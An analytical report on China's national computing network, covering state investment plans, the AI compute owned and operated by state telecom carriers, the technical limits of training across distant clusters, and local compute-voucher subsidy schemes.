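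In April 2026 the Chinese leadership made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, the power grid, telecoms, underground city pipes and logistics. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, and the State Council, China's cabinet, have backed the list. The decision gives the network political priority and makes projects easier to approve and finance, but it didn't by itself give any ministry new powers over private chips. In June an NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

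A draft plan that Bloomberg reported the same month would give the state a much larger role. The NDRC was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). The network would connect the country's scattered computing facilities by 2028, and China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips. Several government bodies and state companies were working on the plan together, according to Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026).

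For scheduling, whether the carriers run the computing centres matters more than the amount of money involved. On the present platforms, a supplier can decline a job by not listing its chips. If a state carrier runs the centre, the government can instruct the carrier as its owner and use the network to send the instruction.

The government doesn't appear to have adopted the draft. At the end of July the NDRC was still working with other departments on a separate plan for each of the six networks, as 刘 (2026) reported in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*. In October the national informatisation plan for 2026–2030 called for faster construction of the computing network, and so did a National Data Administration action plan in November. Official accounts of these plans don't mention the 2 trillion yuan or the 80% quota. The State Council has approved the November telecom plan, which covers some of the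 same ground as the draft, including the national scheduling platform and more clusters of over 10,000 chips. The NDRC may be carrying out parts of the draft without publishing it, but there is no good evidence of that yet.

Several other large sums have appeared in news about the network, and they measure different things.

| Amount (yuan) | Period | What it covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
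| 7 trillion | 2026 | All six networks and related fields | NDRC forecast | CCTV's finance channel |
| 4 trillion | 2026–2030 | New direct investment in the computing network | Outside estimate quoted by the NDRC | 刘 |
| 3.8 trillion | To end of 2030 | Information infrastructure | MIIT's five-year plan | China Daily |
| 2 trillion | Five years | A national network of AI data centres | Unpublished draft | Constantin |

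The 4 trillion yuan is an estimate of investment, not a government budget. The NDRC's spokesperson said that companies make most of the investment in computing power and that the estimate showed how much room there was for private money, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). If both figures cover roughly the same things, the draft plan would account for about half of the expected investment.

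### Could the network train one large model?

Small centres are of little use for training a leading model unless the network can combine them into one cluster. Combining them is much harder than sending separate jobs to separate centres, because the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results.

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust every parameter. They then combine their adjustments before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustments total about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each.

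Two clusters of 10,000 H100s in different cities could each hold a full copy of that model. If a step covers 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, the computing takes about 12 seconds. Sending 2 terabytes each way over an 800 Gbps link takes another 20 seconds. The chips would be idle more than half the time, although good software can overlap some of the sending with the computing. Ten such links would cut the transfer to 2 seconds. One optical fibre can carry dozens of channels on different wavelengths of light, so joining a few big clusters depends mainly on money and engineering.

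Delay is a smaller problem as long as the clusters exchange data only once per step. A signal takes at least 12 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Zhongwei and back, which hardly matters in a 12-second step. But the chips within each cluster split up individual layers of the model, and they may have to exchange results thousands of times per step. A thousand of those exchanges between Beijing and Zhongwei would add at least 12 seconds. These exchanges also need far more bandwidth. One H100 can send data to its neighbours in the same server at about 3,600 Gbps, more than four times the capacity of the whole 800 Gbps link.

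Small centres have problems even sooner. A hundred sites with 100 H100s each have as many chips as one 10,000-chip cluster, but no single site has enough memory to train a trillion-parameter model. Standard methods need roughly 16 terabytes, and 100 H100s have only 8. The model would have to be split across sites in several cities that constantly exchange data. Researchers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before averaging the results. However, this works best when every site can hold the whole model, and the copies can diverge between averages, which may make the final model worse.

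Mixing chip types adds another difficulty. The Ascend chips in Huawei's Atlas 900 system have about 79% of the H100's peak speed. If both types got equal shares of the work, the H100s would wait for about a fifth of every step. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but they also have to make Nvidia's and Huawei's software produce compatible results and allow for different amounts of memory. MIIT's 2025 plan sets a goal of training on mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips. Hong and colleagues also built a prototype of their scheduler and found that it used resources efficiently, but they tested it on ordinary cloud workloads, which are much easier to distribute than a single training run.

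Officials make their boldest claims about the Future Network Experimental Facility, a research network with 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre that links computing centres in 40 cities. It is supposed to let the centres work as one system that performs almost as well as a huge supercomputer, according to Intelligent CIO APAC's *China brings Future Network Experimental Facility into operation*. In a test, it moved 72 terabytes of radio telescope data in about 1.6 hours. The project's engineers said this would take hundreds of days over the ordinary internet.

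That works out at 100 Gbps, which is fast for a long-distance research link. The comparison with the ordinary internet is less impressive, because it implies that the ordinary connection runs at a few tens of megabits per second, slower than many home broadband lines. At 100 Gbps, the two clusters in the earlier example would need 160 seconds to exchange their adjustments after every 12 seconds of computing. The telescope test is good evidence that the facility can move large datasets between cities, but little evidence of how well it would support training.

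*Why America Wins*, a scenario by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives China about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. In the scenario, China begins to pool them in 2026 and eventually puts two-thirds of them into a single national project. The forecasters consider this assumption generous to China and still expect the leading American company to have more computing power. Two-thirds of the official total for September 2026 would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The supercomputing internet has far less, with 200,000 cards that its users share among many unrelated jobs. A secret project might not show up in public figures, but one on that scale would need most of the hyperscalers' chips, and their customers would probably notice.

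A national effort wouldn't need all its chips for one training run, because AI developers also use large amounts of computing power to test ideas, prepare data and run models on practice problems whose results feed back into training. Scattered centres can do much of this work, because each can work on a separate piece and send back a fairly small result. For the main training run, the government would do better to put new chips in one place, as at Zhengzhou.

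## How much compute the state carriers own and operate

The simplest way for the government to gather many chips in one place is to have a company it owns buy them. The three state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are the obvious candidates. Their latest figures add up to about 230 EFLOPS, roughly a tenth of the official national total, including chips that China Mobile rents from others.

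Because the government owns the carriers, it can instruct them as a shareholder, without a new law, permit or subsidy. How much it can decide this way depends on which parts of a data centre the carrier owns.

### Four roles in one data centre

An AI data centre has an owner of the building, an owner of the chips, an operator who manages the chips and a user whose jobs run on them. One company can fill all four roles, or a different company can fill each.

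| Role | What the state can decide if a carrier fills it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Who gets space and power, and on what terms | Racks that China Mobile leases to outside customers |
| Owner of the chips | Which chips to buy, where to put them and who may rent them | China Telecom's own AI clusters |
| Operator | Which jobs run first and which ones stop | Rented chips in China Mobile's cloud |
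| User | What to train or run | The carriers' own AI models |

Owning a building gives a carrier only limited control over a tenant's servers. If ByteDance rents a hall from China Mobile and fills it with its own servers, China Mobile could refuse to renew the lease or, in an extreme case, switch off the electricity. It couldn't make the servers train a different model, because ByteDance controls the software on them.

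A carrier that owns the chips has more say over their use, but its contracts limit that control. If it has rented a cluster to a customer for a year, it has to wait for the term to end, buy the customer out or break the agreement. The operator can act fastest because its software assigns jobs to chips and can move a job to the front of the queue within minutes. Users choose what the chips compute, but only for the time they have paid for.

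To use chips for its own purposes, the state needs a carrier that both owns and operates them. If the carrier owns only the building, the state could deny a tenant computing power but could not easily use that power itself.

### What each carrier counts

The carriers publish their capacity in reports to shareholders, but they don't all count the same thing. The figures below come from China Mobile's *Annual Report 2025* and *2026 Interim Results* (2026), China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), and China Unicom. The oldest figure is from MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025).

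| Carrier | Date | Total reported (EFLOPS) | Own capacity (EFLOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | End of 2024 | – | 29.2 | MLex |
| China Mobile | End of 2025 | 92.5 | Not stated | China Mobile |
| China Mobile | June 2026 | 112.7 | Not stated | China Mobile |
| China Telecom | End of 2025 | 91 | 46 | China Telecom |
| China Telecom | June 2026 | 118.8 | 70.8 | China Telecom |
| China Unicom | End of 2025 | 45 | Not stated | China Unicom |

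China Mobile's total combines chips it installed itself with chips it rents, according to a footnote in the annual report. The company doesn't give the split. It also left the 2024 column blank, which suggests its older figures aren't comparable.

China Mobile's plans allow a rough estimate of how much of its AI compute it rents. The company planned to have more than 34 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, up from 29.2 EFLOPS of self-built capacity a year earlier. If it built only that much, it rented more than 60% of the 92.5 EFLOPS it reported. It may well have built more than it planned, so the rented share could be much lower. The rented chips may be state-owned or private, since China Mobile could be renting them from a city government, a state bank's leasing arm or a private cloud company.

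China Telecom's own capacity is easier to identify because the company reports two figures. It owned 70.8 EFLOPS in June 2026, while the larger figure of 118.8 EFLOPS also includes partners' chips connected to Xirang, its scheduling platform. News reports tend to use the larger figure. In September 2026 the company's general manager, Liu Guiqing, described Xirang as managing more than 118 EFLOPS across different providers, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026). About 40% of that capacity belongs to partners, though a reader could easily assume China Telecom owns all of it.

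The state has only weak control over partners' capacity. China Telecom can send jobs to a partner's chips on terms the partner has accepted, but the partner still owns them. In an earlier count, Xirang had access to 22 EFLOPS from 39 partners, according to TelecomLead's *China Telecom reveals AI deployment strategy during first-half*. But between the two reports, China Telecom added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own capacity and only about 3 from partners.

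China Unicom reported 45 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 without explaining what that covers. Its results for the first half of 2026, as summarised in a company release (China Unicom, 2026), list more than 1.15 million standard racks but no EFLOPS figure.

Adding the broadest totals could count some chips twice. If China Unicom connected a cluster to China Telecom's Xirang, for example, the same chips could appear in both companies' figures. China Telecom's own capacity is the safest of these numbers for measuring ownership.

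### Large clusters and small sites

China Telecom has four clusters of 10,000 GPUs each. Together they would supply 40 EFLOPS if each chip were as fast as an H100, or about 31 if each were as fast as the Ascend chips in Huawei's Atlas 900. Roughly half of the company's own AI compute is therefore in clusters big enough to train a large general model, and the rest is probably in smaller sites. All four clusters mix different types of chip, which makes a single large training run harder.

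China Mobile has several clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, 12 regional AI centres and 1,500 edge nodes, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). Edge nodes are small sites close to users, better suited to inference than to training. China Unicom has also built centres with 10,000 chips.

The carriers have little spare capacity. China Mobile reports utilisation above 90% for its working AI chips, and China Telecom reports 94%. Neither company defines utilisation, so they may count chips as used once customers have rented them, as Xiamen's monitoring system does. Either way, a carrier that wanted 10,000 chips for an urgent government project would probably have to take most of them from existing users.

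### Seven gigawatts and the 2028 goal

China Daily reports that China Mobile's AI data centres have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 gigawatts. That could mean space that customers have agreed to rent or sites that China Mobile has agreed to develop. It is very unlikely to mean AI chips in operation, because 7 gigawatts would run about 5.6 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling. That is more than twice China's official total of AI compute in September 2026.

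China Mobile's own figures also suggest that the 7 gigawatts is a plan for future tenants, perhaps with some existing sites included. The 112.7 EFLOPS it reported in June 2026 would need only about 140 megawatts if the chips were H100s, and little more than 400 megawatts if they were Chinese chips that used three times as much power for the same work. At the end of 2025, the company had 1.5 million standard racks for outside customers, equal to about 3.8 gigawatts, and many of those racks hold ordinary servers.

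China Telecom reported more than 3.2 gigawatts of rack power for the end of 2025 and nearly 8 gigawatts of "total power capacity" six months later. It is very unlikely to have built nearly 5 gigawatts of data centres in that half year, when its total capital spending, including on its phone network, was 32.4 billion yuan. The newer figure probably measures something broader, such as the electricity supply available to its sites.

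China Mobile also aims to have a cluster of 100,000 accelerators and more than 100 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2028, all on Chinese chips. Its total compute has already passed 100 EFLOPS, but that doesn't show it has met the goal, because the total includes rented chips and at least some of its older centres used many foreign ones. MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage* describes a China Mobile centre with nearly 4,000 accelerators where only 33% of the chips were Chinese.

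The two parts of the goal may not refer to the same chips. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would reach 100 EFLOPS only if each were about as fast as an H100. With the Ascend chips in the Atlas 900, it would reach about 78 EFLOPS. China Mobile would need faster chips or, more likely, is including other sites in the 100 EFLOPS. Its target for 2026 is also unclear. Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), an automated digest, lists an aim of more than 48 EFLOPS. The company started the year with 92.5 EFLOPS, so the target must be either an addition to that or a total that excludes some capacity.

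### A bigger share of smaller budgets

The carriers are moving money from phone networks to computing. China Mobile's capital spending was 150.9 billion yuan in 2025, and the company planned to cut it to 136.6 billion in 2026. China Unicom planned to cut its spending to 50 billion, with more than 35% for computing power, according to China Daily (2026).

China Unicom's capital spending is shifting quickly toward computing. In the first half of 2026 it invested 24.1 billion yuan, 37% of which (about 8.9 billion yuan) went to computing. That was over 80% more than it spent on computing a year earlier. China Mobile budgeted 37.3 billion yuan for computing power in 2025, about a quarter of its actual capital spending that year. These sums cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and may include buildings, so they can't be converted directly into EFLOPS.

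The carriers can pay for much of their computing power themselves. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile generated 114.9 billion yuan in cash from its operations and had 53.9 billion left after capital spending. The government can therefore obtain more computing power from the company without funding it from the state budget.

### Orders from Beijing

SASAC, the carriers' state shareholder, controls them through parent groups, which control the listed companies that run the networks and data centres. China Mobile's parent held 68.8% of the listed company at the end of 2025. China Unicom has outside shareholders at two levels, in a Shanghai-listed company and a Hong Kong-listed one, but its state parent controls both. In a filing, China Unicom describes itself as part of the "national team" and lists computing power among its responsibilities as a central state-owned enterprise.

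The Communist Party exercises its own control through appointments. Its Organisation Department chooses the heads of the largest central state companies, including the carriers, and sometimes moves them between competitors. Chen Zhongyue, who became chairman of China Mobile in December 2025, had been chairman of China Unicom and a senior executive at China Telecom. Other senior people at China Mobile came from government or Party bodies. One vice president used to run MIIT's radio bureau. Wang Limin, an executive director until June 2026, had worked for the Party's anti-corruption commission.

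Executives whose next job depends on the Party have a good reason to follow its priorities even without a written order. They also care less about which carrier wins a particular customer, since they may be running a rival in a few years.

In February 2026, SASAC chairman Zhang Yuzhuo told a meeting that central state companies should be key providers of intelligent computing infrastructure, according to Ren's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). The meeting also called for more "effective investment" in computing power and closer coordination between computing and electricity. The companies were left a lot of room to decide how to build. Ren's account mentions no EFLOPS target for any company and doesn't specify which customers or jobs the chips should serve.

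The carriers built quickly in 2026. China Telecom's own AI compute grew by 54% in the first half of the year. But it is hard to know how much of that growth was due to SASAC, because customers were also asking for more chips. In March, six weeks after the meeting, China Mobile announced a plan to cut its total capital spending by 9.5%. SASAC's call may have affected what the company bought, but it evidently didn't increase its total budget.

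SASAC also grades and rewards its companies. It gave its top grade to a cloud computing research programme led by China Telecom, and it chose China Mobile's computing network as one of the ten leading projects by central state companies in 2025, according to China Mobile's *2025 Sustainability Report*. Ambitious managers can see from these honours what their superiors value.

China Mobile's new Office of Computing Power is responsible for planning computing resources and scheduling them centrally. The company has operating subsidiaries in 31 provinces. An order to free up chips for a national project would be much easier to carry out through one office than through each subsidiary separately.

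### Shareholders and profit

The carriers also answer to investors. Private shareholders own almost a third of China Mobile, which paid out 75% of its 2025 profit in dividends. China Telecom paid out the same share of its profit for the first half of 2026. More than two-thirds of China Mobile's dividends go to its state parent, so the government loses income if the company cuts dividends to spend more on chips.

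That choice is getting harder. In the first half of 2026, profit fell 6.3% at China Mobile, about 15% at China Telecom and 34.6% at China Unicom. A higher value-added tax rate explains part of the decline. China Unicom declared no interim dividend, as The Standard's *China Unicom's H1 2026 profit falls 34.6pc as VAT rate rises* (2026) reported.

AI compute is one of the state carriers' few fast-growing businesses. China Mobile's revenue from intelligent computing services rose 130% to 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's rose 95%. Intelligent computing still accounts for only about 1% of China Mobile's operating revenue.

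SASAC and private investors can support the same investments for now because customers want the chips. If SASAC asked the carriers for centres that were bound to lose money, it would be easier to tell whether they put SASAC or private investors first. The unpublished 2 trillion yuan draft plan, which gives the carriers a central role, could become such a case.

### A tender for Ascend servers

China Mobile's tender for 2025–26 AI computing equipment included a package of servers that work with CANN, the software layer that lets AI programs run on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to MLex, which took the results from the national procurement portal, the winners were Henan Kunlun Technology, Sichuan Huakun Zhenyu and Wuhan Yangtze Computing Technology, all Huawei partners that supply servers with Ascend processors.

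By requiring Huawei's CANN software, China Mobile in effect chose Huawei's chips before the bidding began. Bidders could compete to supply the servers, but a company selling Nvidia or Cambricon machines had no chance in that package. The requirement excluded foreign suppliers without naming them, which is one way government policy on Chinese chips affects what the carriers buy.

MLex doesn't report the number of servers or the price, so the package's computing capacity can't be calculated. If the package included a thousand servers with eight Ascend chips each, it would add about 6 EFLOPS, assuming the chips were as fast as those in the Atlas 900.

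The carriers also buy from suppliers other than Huawei. China Mobile uses Biren chips in Hohhot, and Cambricon helped build China Mobile's large centre in Harbin. China Telecom has invested in two potential suppliers, the chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX. China Unicom has adapted its scheduling platform to work with 30 Chinese chips. Spreading orders this way helps several chip designers survive, but it leaves the carriers with hardware that is harder to combine.

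Customers have some influence too. According to MLex, the carriers occasionally bought foreign chips in the past because their customers wanted them.

### Who uses the capacity

The carriers earn much more from data-centre space than from AI computing. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's data centres brought in 19 billion yuan, compared with 5.3 billion from intelligent computing services. China Telecom's revenue from what it calls AI data centres was 34.5 billion yuan in 2025, nearly three times its revenue from AI and intelligent computing services. Much of the space holds ordinary servers, but the carriers still appear to act more as landlords than as suppliers of AI chips.

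Private companies are among the tenants. Demand for AI sites is rising quickly, and China Mobile's revenue from them was almost six times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Where tenants install their own chips, a count by building would assign the compute to the state even though the tenant owns the chips.

Government offices are steadier customers. In a 2026 contract (*2026-2027年度区政务云互联网中心（二）云资源租赁的合同*), the data centre of Shanghai's Fengxian district (上海市奉贤区大数据中心) rents cloud resources from China Mobile's Shanghai subsidiary for one year for 4.834 million yuan. China Mobile provides the machine room. The state is on both sides of this contract, since the user is a district government and the operator belongs to a company owned by the central government. The contract is for general cloud services, so it may involve few AI chips or none.

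State companies use the carriers' computing power. MERICS found that the carriers' clouds had mainly served the government and state-owned enterprises. China Telecom is leading work on a shared pool of computing power for central state companies, and China Mobile has built AI models with large firms in energy, water and agriculture.

The carriers also need chips for their own models. China Mobile has trained a trillion-parameter model in its Jiutian series, and its AI assistant, Lingxi, has more than 130 million monthly users. China Telecom develops the Xingchen family of models. In these cases a carrier can fill all four roles, which gives the state as much say as ownership can provide.

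Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, argued that letting the carriers build their own large models could make China's use of its limited computing power less efficient. The carriers' high utilisation rates don't rule this out, because a cluster can be busy all year training a model that few people choose over one from DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the carriers also sell access to other developers' models. China Telecom's platform offers more than 170, so part of its capacity may serve users of private companies' models.

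### The Xining centre

A large data centre in Xining, the capital of the western province of Qinghai, shows how the four roles can complicate a count. In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the centre's chips came mainly from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. MetaX, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame also supplied chips. MLex attributes the centre to China Telecom, but other coverage of the same broadcast named China Unicom, which is probably correct.

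A state carrier runs the centre, so it counts as state compute if the test is who operates it. The ownership of the chips is less certain. If the carrier bought them from T-Head, they belong to a state company, as Ascend chips in a China Mobile centre do. If Alibaba installed them and kept ownership, the carrier is running a private company's hardware. A purchase seems more likely because the centre has several competing chip suppliers, but the reports of T-Head's role don't confirm it.

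Alibaba would keep some influence after a sale because the carrier would need T-Head's software updates and spare parts, and perhaps its engineers when something went wrong. Alibaba could make the centre less useful by withholding that help, but it couldn't choose which jobs to run. A private start-up could also rent the whole cluster without changing who owns or operates it.

A central state company runs the centre, but outside estimates could leave it out of the state's share. An analyst who assumed that all T-Head chips end up in Alibaba's own cloud would count the centre as private, and a count limited to the eight hubs would miss it because Qinghai isn't in any of them.

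### Other state companies and supercomputers

Other central state companies are building AI compute on a smaller scale. The data centre that the power company China Datang planned in Ulanqab, for instance, would have less than a tenth of the AI compute that China Telecom owned in mid-2026. Power companies have an advantage because they can put data centres next to their own wind farms.

In 2025 China Mobile's network linked three national supercomputing centres and 21 AI computing centres, according to Laoyaoba (2025). The company said it could schedule a sixth of the country's total computing power. As with China Telecom's partners, China Mobile doesn't necessarily own the centres it connects.

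Supercomputers are also hard to add to the carriers' figures. Engineers usually rate them at 64-bit precision, which weather forecasts and physics simulations need, while the official AI statistics use 16-bit precision. A supercomputing centre can also own AI accelerators, as the one in Zhengzhou does, and only those belong in a count of AI compute.

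## Local government computing centres and compute vouchers

Cities and provinces can give orders to the computing centres they own, much as Beijing can to the carriers. They also direct compute through subsidies, by paying part of the cost of computing power that others own. This changes who can afford compute, and on what terms, without the government owning the chips.

Subsidies can pay more than half of a new Shenzhen company's computing bill, which matters a lot to some start-ups, but they have very little effect on the national total. The announced voucher budgets of Shanghai, Hangzhou, Hohhot and one Beijing district add up to only about 1 billion yuan a year, while Tencent alone had 79.2 billion yuan of capital spending in 2025.

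### How a city builds a computing centre

More than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres by November 2025, according to Tao. The city usually assigns the project to a company it owns or to a joint venture it sets up with a technology firm. That company raises the money and buys the machines, often from a chip supplier that also helps run them. The city then looks for users, such as local universities, government offices and start-ups.

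The money tends to come from both public funds and bank loans. Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, set up a 2 billion yuan investment fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure. The fund had invested 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026 (张 and 徐, 2026). The city also subsidises computing and electricity, and is promoting its own Poyang Lake computing centre.

Hangzhou subsidises interest on loans for new computing projects worth at least 50 million yuan. Under the city's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), the government pays up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest, with a limit of half the total interest and 10 million yuan a year per company. On a loan of 500 million yuan at 3%, the builder would owe 15 million yuan a year in interest, and the city could pay 7.5 million of it. Only projects in the government's own layout plan qualify, so officials can decide which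 centres get subsidised loans even when a private company builds them.

Jixi, an old coal-mining city in the north-east, shows how ambitious these projects became. Pan reports in *Tech war*, a *South China Morning Post* article, that the city signed a deal with a Hainan construction company in May 2024 for a 14 billion yuan data centre. All the suppliers were to be Chinese, including Tencent Cloud and the chip designer Enflame.

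Pan gives no capacity for the Jixi centre, but Inner Mongolia's threshold for its largest AI projects pairs 10 billion yuan with 10 EFLOPS. At that ratio, the money in the Jixi deal would buy about 14 EFLOPS. China Mobile's centre in Harbin, in the same province as Jixi, has about half that capacity from 18,000 Chinese chips, and China Mobile has customers nationwide. It is hard to see who would have used 14 EFLOPS in Jixi. The deal is evidence of what the city hoped to build, and it doesn't belong in a count of working chips.

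An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told Pan that provincial governments gave little thought to how a centre would operate after it was built. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a research body under the NDRC, had warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans. Both complaints make sense because a city can count the investment when it signs the contract, and the supplier gets paid when it delivers the machines, whether or not anyone uses them.

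A centre that belongs to a city company counts as state compute if the test is ownership. But the central government can't instruct that company as directly as it can China Mobile. It would have to go through the provincial and city governments, and local officials may prefer to keep the chips for local firms.

### How a voucher works

A compute voucher is a promise to pay part of a customer's bill for rented AI chips. Under most schemes, the customer pays the bill first and then applies for some of the money back.

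The 2026 notice *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, from Shanghai's economy and IT commission (上海市经济信息化委), sets out the city's current procedure for compute vouchers. An applicant has to operate in Shanghai, work on AI models or agents, and rent compute from a supplier with which it has no ownership ties. It can apply by itself or through the supplier, in one of four rounds a year. The voucher covers the chips but not storage, networking or security.

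The checks on voucher applications are strict. The applicant lists every job it ran, with the chip model, the number of chips, the size of the AI model, the amount of training data and the start and finish times to the second. A sample in the notice shows a company that rented 128 Nvidia A800s for 90 days and used 10,190 of the 11,520 chip-days, or 88.46%. At the review, the applicant brings its log files so that the experts can check any job on the list. An accounting firm audits the contracts, invoices and bank payments, and the district government also checks the application.

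Shenzhen's "training voucher" (训力券) is closer to a real voucher. The city approves an amount before the work is done, and the customer uses the voucher as part payment. Under 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026), the supplier claims the money from the city after finishing the job. A Shenzhen start-up therefore needs less cash up front, but the supplier has to wait for part of its payment.

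Suppliers in Shenzhen need a telecom licence, software that logs usage and at least 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit compute, according to the city's 2025 supplier guide. That is about 300 H100-equivalents, which excludes very small operators. The guide does not require Chinese chips. Shanghai's sample audit likewise lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although the city may have reused an old form.

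Beijing is more restrictive. Its *算力券政策申报说明* (2026) excludes any computing equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. It doesn't name specific chips, so more products can be excluded without changing the voucher rules.

### Five schemes and one bill

The terms differ widely. The rates and ceilings below come from Shanghai's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), Shenzhen's October 2025 guide for applicants, the Beijing document, Jiangxi province's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), and 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), which covers E-Town, an industrial district in south-east Beijing.

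| Scheme | Share of the bill paid | Ceiling per applicant (yuan) | Announced budget (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Up to 30% from the city; up to 100% for at most a year with district money | No general ceiling stated | 600 million |
| Shenzhen | Up to 50%, or 60% for firms less than a year old | 10 million a year | Limited, but no total stated |
| Beijing (city) | Up to 10%, 20% or 50%, depending on the project | 0.3 million to 30 million | Not stated |
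| Beijing E-Town | Up to 30% of the GPU charges | 20 million a year | 100 million a year |
| Jiangxi | Up to 20% | 1 million a year | Limited, but no total stated |

Suppose a nine-month-old start-up rents 128 chips for 90 days at an illustrative price of 10 yuan per chip-hour. It uses 276,480 chip-hours, so the bill is about 2.76 million yuan before tax.

In Shenzhen the company could get 60% off and pay 1.11 million yuan, or 4 yuan per chip-hour. If it finished early and the final bill were 2 million yuan, the voucher would be worth at most 1.2 million, because the city pays a share of the final bill rather than of the original contract. A year later the company would be too old for the higher rate and would pay half the bill.

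The same start-up would pay about 1.94 million yuan in Shanghai or E-Town at the 30% rate, and 2.21 million in Jiangxi. Under Beijing's city-wide scheme, it might get only 10% off for a newly registered model and pay 2.49 million. Districts in Shanghai could reduce the cost to zero for up to a year. These are maximum rates, so an applicant that meets every condition may still get less.

Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) capped compute vouchers at 3 million yuan per applicant in 2024 and has since raised the cap to 10 million. In July 2026, Shanghai added another subsidy of up to 40 million yuan for companies that rent computing power for industrial AI (Yicai Global, 2026).

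### Budgets and payments

Local governments announce their voucher budgets more readily than their actual spending. The budgets of Shanghai (600 million yuan), Hangzhou (250 million), E-Town (100 million) and Hohhot (50 million) total 1 billion yuan a year, if Shanghai repeats its budget annually. News reports sometimes give a larger figure for Shanghai alone, as in GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). That figure probably includes two other kinds of voucher in the city's 2025 measures, 300 million yuan for using AI models and 100 million for buying training data, which bring the 600 million for compute to 1 billion.

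The four places' combined budget of 1 billion yuan is tiny compared with investment in computing infrastructure. The NDRC quoted an outside estimate of 4 trillion yuan over five years for the computing network, an average of 800 billion a year. The four budgets equal about 0.1% of that yearly average. Even if all the other schemes in China together had ten times as much money, vouchers would total less than 1.5% of it.

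Rental spending is a fairer comparison, since vouchers pay for renting chips, not building data centres. CAICT estimates in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) that China's market for AI computing services exceeded 130 billion yuan in 2025. About 50 billion of that was consumer services such as cloud PCs, which leaves 80 billion for business customers. The four budgets equal a little over 1% of the business market.

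Vouchers could help pay for a somewhat larger share of the chips, because each one covers only part of a bill. At an average rate of 30%, 1 billion yuan would support 3.3 billion yuan of rentals. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would rent about 38,000 chips for a full year. If each were as fast as an H100, they would provide about 1.5% of the 2,592 EFLOPS in the official count for the end of September 2026.

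Actual payments are probably lower, because some applicants fail the checks and others use fewer chips than they had planned. In Shenzhen, the city pays nothing for an approved voucher until a supplier redeems it, and expired vouchers can't be redeemed. Jiangxi can lower the subsidy rate for everyone if approved claims exceed the year's budget. If claims were one and a half times the budget, a 20% subsidy would fall to about 13%.

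Higher prices can also offset a voucher. The broker's note *Token暴增推动估值重构* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud announced price rises of up to 34% for AI computing and storage in March 2026. After a 34% rise, a chip that had cost 10 yuan an hour would cost 13.4 yuan, and a customer with a 30% voucher would pay 9.4 yuan, only slightly less than the original price. When chips are scarce, subsidised customers also bid against one another for them, so part of the public money is likely to go to the companies that own the chips.

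### Half-price electricity for Chinese chips

Electricity discounts go to the data centre instead of its customers, and some depend on which chips it uses. Tao reports discounts of up to 50% for large sites with Chinese chips in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, but this is a maximum, and the average saving may be much smaller.

A discount that large would fully offset the extra electricity cost of chips half as efficient as H100s, but not that of much less efficient chips, and it wouldn't help with software. At Hohhot's price of 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, 10,000 H100s cost about 40 million yuan a year to power, excluding cooling. Chinese chips that needed twice as much electricity for the same work would cost 80 million yuan at full price and 40 million at half price. If they needed three times as much, they would cost 60 million even after the discount.

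The discount may no longer have much effect on chip choice at centres with state funding, since newer rules require them to use Chinese chips. It matters more to private companies that can still choose.

### Computing supermarkets and computing banks

Vouchers help a small company only if it can find chips to rent. In April 2026 MIIT started a campaign to make AI training and inference cheaper and easier to get for small and medium-sized firms (Trivium China, *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs*, 2026). The ministry wants a low-cost service to reach at least 10 of the 15 industries in the official classification of such firms by the end of 2028 (GMT8 Press, *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes inclusive computing power*, 2026).

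The campaign includes trials of computing supermarkets, like the marketplace on the national platform, and computing banks. According to the broker GF Securities, cited in 环球网's *上海提出对企业开展AI研发应用,给予“算力券”“模型券”等支持* (2026), a computing bank takes in capacity that its owner doesn't currently need and lends it to others. For example, a factory with 50 chips idle at night could deposit their time and draw on other chips during a busy week.

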